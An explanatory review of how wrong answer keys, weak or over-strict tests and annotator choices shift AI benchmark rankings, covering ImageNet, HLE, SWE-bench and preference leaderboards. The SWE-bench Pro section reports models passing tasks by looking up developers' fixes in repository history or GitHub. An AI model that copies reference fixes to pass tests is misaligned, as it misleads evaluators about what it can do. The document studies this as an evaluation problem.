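Builders of hard benchmarks often keep only the items that current models fail. But a model also fails an item when the key is wrong, so this filter tends to keep mislabelled items. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. The original labels were wrong for 11.1 percent of all the images, 28 percent of those that one ResNet-50 classifier failed, and 61 percent of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers failed.

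A short formula shows why. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, c the share of mislabelled images that pass the filter, and f the share of all images that pass. The share of wrong labels among the images that remain is then

θ = πc / f

The strictest filter kept about 21 percent of the mislabelled images but less than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones. As the filter gets stricter, f falls faster than c, and θ rises. Guo found that the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halved. Only 11 percent of the images that all 66 classifiers missed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a benchmark builder would want.

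The exact rates depend on who does the relabelling. According to an earlier relabelling of ImageNet, 15.7 percent of all labels were wrong, as were 69 percent of those on the hardest images. Careful checking after the filter can also prevent the problem. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear photographs of single objects from those that a classifier had misclassified. Guo estimates that about 10 percent of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

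ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one strong model could not classify in any of 324 crops. Half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32 percent of these, every accepted answer was wrong. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on this half, accepting only the classes that people had found in each image and leaving out images where they had found none. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

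Correcting so many labels had little effect partly because the gains and losses largely cancelled. The corrections turned 26 percent of the best model's supposed errors into correct answers, but 13 percent of its supposedly correct answers into errors, so its accuracy rose by only 1 point, from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. The classifiers also ranged from ordinary ResNets to models pretrained on up to billions of images, so many pairs were probably too far apart in accuracy to change order.

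Wrong keys can still hide differences between the best systems. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, argues that they lower the scores of strong systems most, because a weak system would have got the question wrong anyway. Zhang corrected 106 of the 1,082 items in a benchmark of questions about long documents, mostly by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but got no mark for. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it could favour that system in a new ranking, because it is less likely to find keys that wrongly deny a mark only to the system's rivals.

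### Humanity's Last Exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from subject experts. Guo lists it among the benchmarks that accepted only questions current models failed, which makes wrong answer keys likely.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the questions in two stages. First, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts used both kinds of evidence to decide which items were sound, and accepted 668 unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the items that seemed fixable, and in-house experts settled on final versions of 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, often because a decision needed rarer expertise or an assumption that the question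 did not state.

The revised items make up 46 percent of the test, but not all of them had wrong keys. Some needed only a better explanation, which does not affect scores. The average model gained 34 points on the items with a changed question or answer and 9 points on the whole test. This implies that these items made up about a quarter of the text-only questions used for scoring.

The table gives the scores of seven models, each averaged over five attempts per question. The last two columns cover only the items with a changed question or answer.

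| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

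On the full test, the order stayed the same except for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, which had been tied. Zhai and colleagues' table puts Claude ahead after the revision, but the slightly different gains in their text would put Qwen ahead. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but the revision raised Qwen3-Max's score slightly less than the average model's.

On the changed items, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Its overall rank did not change, because the revision only narrowed its gap to Gemini 3 Pro from 7.1 points to 4.9. If it had started 2 points behind, the same revision would have put it ahead.

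### Why some orders moved and others held

A correction is more likely to change the order of models when it helps some much more than others, relative to the original gaps between their scores. The share of wrong keys does not predict which orders will change. Fewer than a tenth of POPE's "yes" keys were wrong, yet its order changed almost completely, while ImageNet-Hard's order did not change even though 32 percent of its images lacked a correct label. For the four studies that give scores for every model, the table compares how unevenly the correction helped the models with how far apart they were originally. "Spread" is the difference between the highest and lowest value, in points.

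| Benchmark | Models | Spread of original scores | Lowest and highest gain | Spread of gains ÷ spread of scores | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 100 items | 16 | 17 | −4, +19 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| POPE | 17 | 4.4 | −0.6, +5.5 | 1.4 | 0.00 |
| 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, writing errors removed | 10 | 34.8 | +1.2, +10.2 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| HLE | 7 | 20.5 | +7.8, +11.5 | 0.2 | 0.99 |

In the first two studies, the models' gains differed by more than their original scores did. Chance probably widened the spread of gains on BIRD, which had only 100 items, but the original keys also favored some models over others. BIRD's key rewarded models that made the same mistakes as the annotators, and POPE's rewarded models that were quick to answer yes. On HLE, all seven models had failed most of the faulty items, averaging 14 percent on them, so the repairs raised their scores by similar amounts.

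A wide overall spread of scores keeps the order stable only between models whose scores are far apart. In the multiple-choice study, the top six models started within 5.3 points of one another, and removing the badly written questions changed the rank of all six. The four models below them, which trailed by at least 10 points, all kept their ranks.

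## Do stricter tests change the order of coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The best-known benchmarks for coding agents belong to the SWE-bench family, which uses tests to judge whether an agent's code is correct. Two research projects added stricter tests to SWE-bench and regraded work that agents had already submitted. In one, no agent moved by more than three places. In the other, all 30 agents changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth.

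### How hidden tests grade a patch

Each SWE-bench task starts from a problem report that a real software project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch (a set of edits to the code) without ever seeing the tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken the rest of the program. The agent gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

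The tests come from the developers' fix, known as the reference patch. Developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can misjudge other solutions.

Some tests accept a wrong patch. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python charting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in x and y, but the test used only data with missing values in both. An IBM agent's patch removed missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. It passed the test but fails when only x has a missing value.

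Other tests reject correct patches. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by name. OpenAI found that many valid solutions fail because the problem report never mentions this function.

As with wrong answer keys, a high error rate does not by itself show that the order is wrong. The errors must also hit some agents harder than others. Let a be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, v the share of its wrong patches that the tests accept, and w the share of its correct patches that they reject. Then

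observed score = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)v

Suppose the tests accept a share v of wrong patches and reject a share w of correct ones. If v and w are the same for every agent, the gap between two agents' scores is their true gap multiplied by 1 − v − w. For example, if v is 10 percent and w is 20 percent, an agent that really solves 70 percent of tasks scores 59, and one that solves 65 percent scores 55.5. But if the weaker agent is better at guessing the developers' choices, and the tests reject only 10 percent of its correct patches, it scores 62 and overtakes the stronger one.

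### Two sets of stricter tests

UTBoost used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. Yu and colleagues also repaired the benchmark's log reader, which had misread test names in more than half of the tasks. When they regraded the patches that had passed, they found 176 wrong ones on Lite and 169 on Verified. On Verified, the new tests caught 92 of the 169, and only the repaired log reader caught the other 77.

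The corrections changed 18 of 44 ranks on Lite (40.9 percent) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24.4 percent). The effect was smaller than these percentages suggest. No agent on Lite lost more than 2.7 points, while the original scores ran from 0.3 to 48, and no agent overtook another that had been more than 1.4 points ahead. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent led an agent called devlo by 0.8 points before the corrections and tied with it for first place afterward.

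*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, searched for weak tests more aggressively. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the fix affected but the existing tests did not run. It also wrote faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed every test, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents on Verified, including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks.

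The average agent lost 14.6 points, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82. The leader, TRAE with a ByteDance model, dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, rose from second to first. On the same 30 agents, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 patches, and the correlation was 0.98.

Small changes in score were enough to cause some of this movement, because the 30 agents started within 8.4 points of one another. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the top 30 on Verified as of July 2026 and found that neighbours in the ranking differed by a median of one task in 500. When they compared neighbours on the tasks that only one of the two had solved, none of the 29 pairs differed by more than chance could explain. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294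 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 pairs did.

### The scaffold matters as well as the model

The stricter tests also lowered some agents' scores much more than others'. Losses among the top 30 ranged from 10.6 to 18.4 points, a spread almost as wide as the spread in the original scores. The language model explains only part of the difference. The table shows three models that each appear in the SWE-ABS ranking with more than one scaffold.

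| Model | Scaffold | Original score (rank) | With stricter tests (rank) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | live-SWE-agent | 77.4 (2) | 65.4 (1) | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 74.2 (15) | 56.8 (22) | 17.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Sonar Foundation Agent | 75.0 (8) | 64.2 (2) | 10.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent | 70.6 (29) | 54.4 (28) | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | Prometheus 1.2.1 | 74.4 (13) | 58.4 (17) | 16.0 |
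| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 71.8 (20) | 61.2 (11) | 10.6 |

In each case one scaffold lost over 5 points more than the other, and for GPT-5 the two scaffolds changed order. Perhaps some scaffolds lead the model to check more unusual inputs before it submits a patch. The differences are sometimes smaller. Four agents labelled as using Claude 4 Sonnet all lost between 13 and 16 points.

Yu and colleagues also ranked 29 models that all ran in the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The ten best lost 15 to 19 points each. With the scaffold held fixed, these losses were as large as those in the main ranking but more alike. No model moved more than three places, and the published ranks give a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Much of this stability comes from the wide range of scores, from 8 to 74 percent. But even the ten best models, which spanned less than 10 points, changed order only by two swaps between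 neighbours.

A ranking of agents doesn't reliably show how the models inside them rank. Liu and colleagues found that one Claude model's score on the original tests varied by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds. They warn that teams choose models and scaffolds together, so the scaffold may not have caused the whole difference.

### Do the new tests reject correct patches?

A stricter test improves the ranking only if the patches it rejects are wrong. UTBoost flagged a patch when it and the reference patch gave different results on a new test. That comparison alone cannot distinguish a mistake from a legitimate alternative. Two of the researchers then examined the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original tests had been inadequate. This is a sensible check, but Yu and colleagues do not report how often correct patches were rejected.

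SWE-ABS had more safeguards. GPT-5 reviewed its own tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy. Three model judges also decided whether altered versions of the reference patch were still correct, and another step loosened any test that rejected a correct version. On a sample of 100 altered patches, the automatic verdicts matched human judgments 98 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 still had over-strict new tests, which required details specific to the reference patch. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest that occurred when it tried to display a certain kind of data. The developers' patch fixed the crash and also limited the displayed text to 42 characters. The new test enforced that limit, although the problem report did not require it.

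The researchers corrected these tests before producing the main results. Leaving out all 53 tasks instead raises the correlation from 0.82 to 0.86, so these tasks do not explain most of the change in the ranking. They make up 10.6 percent of the tasks but still account for 23 percent of the rejections after the correction. Agents may actually get these tasks wrong more often, or some of the tests may still be too strict.

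The researchers also describe 10.6 percent as the rate of wrong rejections, but it is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. They examined 100 rejected patches by hand and sorted them by type of error, mostly faulty logic or incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches that the tests had rejected.

Whether a patch is correct sometimes depends on what counts as part of the task. One problem report, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is a request for a new way of passing a database password to another program. The reference patch also converts the password to text, but 25 accepted patches do not. All 25 fail a new test that uses a number as the password. A careful programmer might have included the conversion, but a literal reading of the request does not require it.

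Both projects regraded only patches that had passed the original tests, so their new rankings can correct for wrongly accepted patches but not for wrongly rejected ones.

### What the 2026 audits found

Three audits in 2026 also looked for wrong rejections. In February, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem description of at least 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the examined tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the description did not mention.

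OpenAI had picked these tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks are more likely to end up in such a selection, so the 59.4 percent does not describe the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be faulty. The selection also made it harder to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because those errors occur on tasks that models appear to solve.

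OpenAI did not publish a corrected ranking, but it found that the errors might favour models that remember the developers' fixes, because these models can pass tests that reject other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed knowledge of the software release that introduced it. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified, more than the gap between first and eighth place in the SWE-ABS ranking.

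OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. In May, the startup Datacurve published an audit of it while launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each and had a language model judge the patches. Datacurve reported 8.5 percent wrong acceptances and 24 percent wrong rejections. These add up to roughly the one third of all verdicts that it called wrong, so they appear to be shares of all runs, not values of v and w. Datacurve gives 8 and 25 percent on its DeepSWE site.

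The sample is small, the judge can be wrong, and Datacurve gains if customers distrust SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSWE by 14 points, but DeepSWE uses different and longer tasks, so its ranking does not show how better tests would affect the ranking on SWE-bench Pro.

The models' order could change if copied fixes didn't count as passes. The benchmark's files contained the project's full history, including the developers' fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed by looking up the fix in more than 12 percent of their reviewed runs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Discounting those passes would lower each Claude model's score by about 12 points and leave the GPT scores unchanged, although the Claude models might have solved some of the tasks without looking up the fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of such copying,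 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1 percent. This audit did not produce a new ranking either.

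In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks. They report that removing the tasks it flagged raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 percent and changed the model rankings. SWE-ABS lowered scores on the same benchmark because it looked only for incorrect solutions that the tests had accepted.

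### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Of the repairs, 228 concerned the grading software or its environment, and 119 mostly added requirements that the tests had enforced but the instructions had left out. Under the team's rule, the instructions must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks. The test with a number as the password would therefore be fair only if the task mentioned such passwords.

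To check each rewritten instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text, and that solution had to pass the hidden tests. This checks for wrong rejections more directly than UTBoost or SWE-ABS did. The team also blocked the models' access to outside sites. Before the block, one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a drop of about 16 points on the original benchmark.

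On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1 percent. Opus 5 fails about four tasks and Fable 5.1 about six, so even a few undetected faulty tests could determine which model ranks first.

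## Does it matter who does the annotating?

When labels record people's preferences, two groups can disagree without either being wrong, so their disagreement can't be corrected the way a wrong answer key can. In one comparison of six models, experts and crowdworkers often preferred different answers, yet their votes produced the same ranking. In other studies, which compared more models or models closer in performance, changing the annotator pool (the people who supply the labels) moved some models by several places.

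### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within each group do not vary, but the two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons.

Each pool had only two annotators, so when they disagreed there was no majority. Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two pools gave different labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie) on 23.6 percent of these items, and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Items on which annotators in the same pool agree are probably easier than average, so Jha treats 9.2 percent as a minimum.

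Jha then ranked the six models once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and the two rankings were identical. In the human votes from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited named opposite winners on 8.5 percent of 246 items, but the six models ranked the same with either group's votes.

The rankings matched because most of the disagreements cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. But disagreements do not cancel out when someone uses the labels one at a time, for example to check how often a judge model agrees with people. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of MultiPref, and each agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so the same judge would show higher agreement in a report that used crowdworkers as the standard.

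### Would a longer leaderboard survive?

Jha argues that the order did not change mainly because the models were far enough apart. The standard deviation is 1.9 points for the six shifts in win rate and 2.6 points for the difference between two models' shifts. Under the rule that compares a lead with the size of the change, one pair on this leaderboard, 0.8 points apart, had a 38 percent chance of swapping places.

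To extend this to other leaderboards, Jha spreads K models evenly over the same 20-point range and assumes that their shifts are independent and normally distributed. The published figures match

P(at least one swap) = 1 − Φ(g/s)^(K−1)

where g is the gap between neighbours and s is 2.6 points. The last column below adds the average Kendall's tau that the same assumptions imply.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that some model moves | Average tau |
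|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.9997 | 0.86 |

With ten models, at least one almost always changes rank, but the changes are small. On average, only about two of the 45 pairs of models reverse order.

Jha resampled MultiPref's items and ranked the models again under both pools. At least one model moved in 28 percent of the samples, which matches the formula's 0.28 for six models only by coincidence. The formula's figure assumes equal gaps of 4 points, while the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 0.6, and the closest pair alone has a 38 percent chance of swapping. The resampling also varies the items and keeps the same annotators' labels, whereas the formula models new shifts.

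Uneven gaps make a swap more likely, so in this respect the figures for longer leaderboards are too low. Jha makes the same point about real leaderboards, where models bunch together. But a ten-model leaderboard that included much weaker models would cover more than 20 points, making a swap less likely.

A bigger weakness is that the 1.9-point standard deviation comes from only six shifts. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.7 points. At 1.2 points, the chance that at least one model changes position on a ten-model leaderboard falls to about 0.55.

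### Two samples from one pool

Part of the 1.9 points comes from ordinary disagreement between annotators rather than from expertise. Two new crowdworkers per item would also have sometimes disagreed with the first two, which would have shifted the win rates.

Jha's figures allow a rough estimate of this part. Under the rule that Jha used to settle splits, the pools named opposite winners on 29.8 percent of all items, and on another 15.1 percent one pool named a winner where the other had a tie. If a win earns 1 and a tie 0.5, the first kind of disagreement changes a model's credit by 1 and the second by 0.5. The average squared change is

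0.298 × 1² + 0.151 × 0.5² = 0.336

Each model appears in about 3,490 comparisons. If two samples from one pool disagreed this often, and at random, the shift in a model's win rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.336/3,490), or 1.0 point. Subtracting that variance would leave a standard deviation of √(1.9² − 1.0²), or about 1.6 points, due to the difference between the pools. The chance that some model changes position on a ten-model leaderboard would then be about 0.8 instead of 0.86.

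The random part could also be larger than 1.0 point. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out that the same person usually labels many items and brings the same biases to all of them. If a crowdworker who likes long answers judges 500 items, a wordy model gains on many of them, and those gains do not average out. A second group of crowdworkers would have other habits. Splitting each pool in two and ranking the models with each half would test this directly, but Jha does not report such a test.

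In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random subsets of MT-Bench's 65 annotators, took the majority label for each answer and ranked the six models. On average, a model's best and worst ranks across the draws were one place apart. A change of one place between two annotator pools is therefore weak evidence that the pools differ.

### When two annotators split

Each of Jha's pools had two annotators, so ranking the models on all 10,461 items required a rule for cases where the two disagreed. Jha tried four rules, and one of them reordered four of the six models.

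| How a split counts | Opposite winners | Kendall's tau | Models that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A if either annotator chose A, otherwise B | 29.8% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always a tie | 2.5% | 1.00 | 0 |
| B if either annotator chose B, otherwise a tie | 9.4% | 1.00 | 0 |
| A if either annotator chose A, otherwise a tie | 16.8% | 0.47 | 4 |

A and B are only the positions of the two answers. The labels favoured B by 1.78 to 1, and the last rule gives B a win only if both annotators chose it. The rule in the third row applies the same requirement to A and does not change the ranking, so Jha attributes the last rule's effect to the imbalance between A and B, not to the annotators' opinions.

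An analyst can apply such a rule without meaning to. Some software breaks ties between labels alphabetically, and the first rule in the table follows the same order. The choice of rule also affects how much the pools seem to disagree. On the same data, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent depending on the rule.

Ordinary choices about how to count ties can also change a ranking. Bonagiri and colleagues tried six ways of turning MT-Bench votes into scores. GPT-4 came first under five of them, but GPT-3.5 overtook it under the sixth, which counted a tie as a win for both sides.

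### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Researchers in machine translation met this problem earlier. WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, relied partly on crowdworkers for its rankings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators reassess translations from the 2020 competition, with ten sets in each of two language pairs. Human translators had produced some of the sets.

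One group of six professionals per language pair marked every error and classified it by type and severity. A major error usually carried a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1. A separate group of six professionals rated each sentence from 0 to 6, and crowdworkers used the same scale. These two sets of ratings therefore differ mainly in who gave them, although three professionals rated each sentence and only one crowdworker did. The table shows six of the ten entries for Chinese to English.

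| Translation | Rank by crowdworkers' ratings | Rank by professionals' ratings | Rank by marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Human translator A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| VolcTrans | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Human translator B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| WeChat AI | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In the published ranks, crowdworkers and professionals ordered 17 of the 45 pairs of entries differently, which gives a tau of about 0.22. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, because the crowdworkers' average ratings put eight of the ten entries within 0.12 points of one another. But the two groups of professionals, working separately and with different methods, produced the same order apart from one tie, so random differences between small groups of professionals cannot explain why the crowdworkers' order was so different.

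For English to German, the same change of pool reversed only three pairs, and tau was 0.87. These translations differed more in quality. The professionals' average ratings spanned 1.84 points, compared with 0.45 for Chinese to English, so a similar change in the ratings had less effect on the order.

Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check. One German entry was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, behind the two ordinary human translations, and crowdworkers ranked it fifth. It came last in WMT's own results, although the raters there were researchers and translators. WMT averaged less than half a rating per sentence after quality control and usually rated different documents for different systems, so the raters' occupation was not the only thing that mattered.

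Even the professionals differed in strictness. In Chinese-to-English translation, one rater's average penalty was 29 percent below the mean and another's was 26 percent above it. As with Voorhees's assessors, this did little harm to the ranking, because each rater assessed all ten translations of any document they rated. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), expert error marking has since become a common standard at WMT for testing automatic measures of translation quality.

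Annotators who call themselves experts are not necessarily more accurate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for other crowdworkers and 80.8 percent for local students with training in the field. The professional translators in *Beyond Prompts* (2026), by contrast, had to pass an editing test and an interview before they rated anything.

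### Younger and older users

Differences in skill matter less when people judge which chatbot they prefer, but differences in taste may matter more. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard that compares 28 models using judgments from 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or a tie overall and on each of four qualities.

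Petrova and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. It gives each AI model a general score, plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. They weighted the groups to match census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best.

Models' ranks within a group differed from their overall ranks by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

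Chance accounts for some of this movement. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, and Petrova and colleagues do not report how far ranks move between random groups of the same size. But chance alone probably does not explain why age stands out. Petrova and colleagues divided each country into three age groups, four ethnic groups and three or five political groups, so the age groups were on average no smaller than the others, and their ranks should have been no noisier.

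It is harder to tell whether younger and older people have different tastes or ask about different things. If older participants asked more about health and younger ones more about technology, the two groups' votes would rank the models on different mixes of questions. Having both groups judge the same conversations would separate the two explanations.

All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants. Prolific earns money by finding research participants, so it benefits if evaluators decide they need representative samples. The researchers have released their data, so others can check the figures. Prolific's Bhatia (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that the leaderboard had grown to 54 models by July 2026. A longer list is usually more sensitive to such differences in opinion.

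The order also depended on the quality participants were judging. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. Magistral Medium ranked second on how smoothly it interacted, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. Few everyday conversations give a model the chance to do something unsafe, and participants called 65 percent of the trust comparisons a tie, compared with 10 percent when choosing an overall winner. The trust ranking is therefore based on much less information than the others.

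An earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024), found that model rankings differed by region. Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from many countries to talk to 21 models, then compared rankings on a subset of conversations balanced between neutral and controversial topics. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this movement may be noise, because random samples of 100 people also gave very unstable rankings. But preferences still differed among people who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists.

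### Error or real difference?

Researchers interpret disagreement among annotators in different ways. One view is that every answer has a true quality and that annotators measure it imperfectly. The classic method for this case is Dawid and Skene's (1979), which estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with everyone else's, and uses these estimates to infer the correct label for each item.

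Bonagiri and colleagues' method keeps the remaining uncertainty in the score. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct and a 40 percent chance of being partly correct, it gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, instead of full marks. On MT-Bench, the method reduced the average gap between a model's best and worst ranks from 1.0 place to 0.67. It made no difference on two datasets where the rankings were already stable, and made ranks slightly less stable on a small medical dataset.

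The other view is that people want different things, so an item may have no single correct label. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) treat the whole spread of ratings as the truth about a subjective item. They simulated comparisons of two models, using data fitted to real ratings of toxic and offensive posts. Even five to ten ratings per item were often too few for a reliable comparison, and on a fixed budget it could be better to rate fewer items up to 100 times each.

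Bonagiri and colleagues also describe disagreement as a signal, but their method assumes that each answer has one true level of quality. It therefore treats annotators whose taste consistently differs from the majority's as unreliable and gives them less weight. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could hide genuine minority views, so a more stable ranking does not always reflect people's preferences more accurately.

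If disagreement between annotators is error, a leaderboard has one correct order, and more ratings or better annotators will bring it closer to that order. The translation results fit this view fairly well, because a mistranslated sentence is wrong whether or not a crowdworker notices.

If the disagreement is real, a single leaderboard is a weighted vote. Suppose that younger people put model A ahead by d₁ points, older people put model B ahead by d₂ points, and younger people make up a share w of the voters. A leads overall if

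w > d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

If d₁ is 6 and d₂ is 4, A ranks first when more than 40 percent of the voters are young, and B ranks first when fewer are. Another million votes from the same mix of people would make the ranking more precise but would not correct it for a different mix. HUMAINE weights votes using census data, while a public site such as Arena counts votes from whoever visits.

Weighting also cannot produce a winner that everyone prefers. In the American sample that Kirk and colleagues analysed, the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice among the four models shown. A developer who wants to serve a particular group needs that group's ranking, which can differ a lot from the overall one.

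Having the same people repeat their ratings can help separate error from real differences between them. If people often change their minds when they see the same pair of answers again, much of the disagreement is error. If each person keeps giving the same verdict but they still disagree with one another, the difference is probably real, or at least comes from a lasting gap in knowledge.

### Questions with more than one defensible rating

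A single person may also find two ratings equally reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy, which arises when the rating criteria allow several valid interpretations. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. An instruction can be ambiguous because it leaves out context, or vague because it depends on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

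Most rating tasks force people to choose one option, which hides this uncertainty. Suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic, and 60 answer no. All 60 may be sure, or 30 of them may think yes would be just as reasonable, in which case 70 people in total accept yes. The recorded votes are the same in both cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, proves that the forced answers are not enough to tell such cases apart, even if nobody makes a careless mistake.

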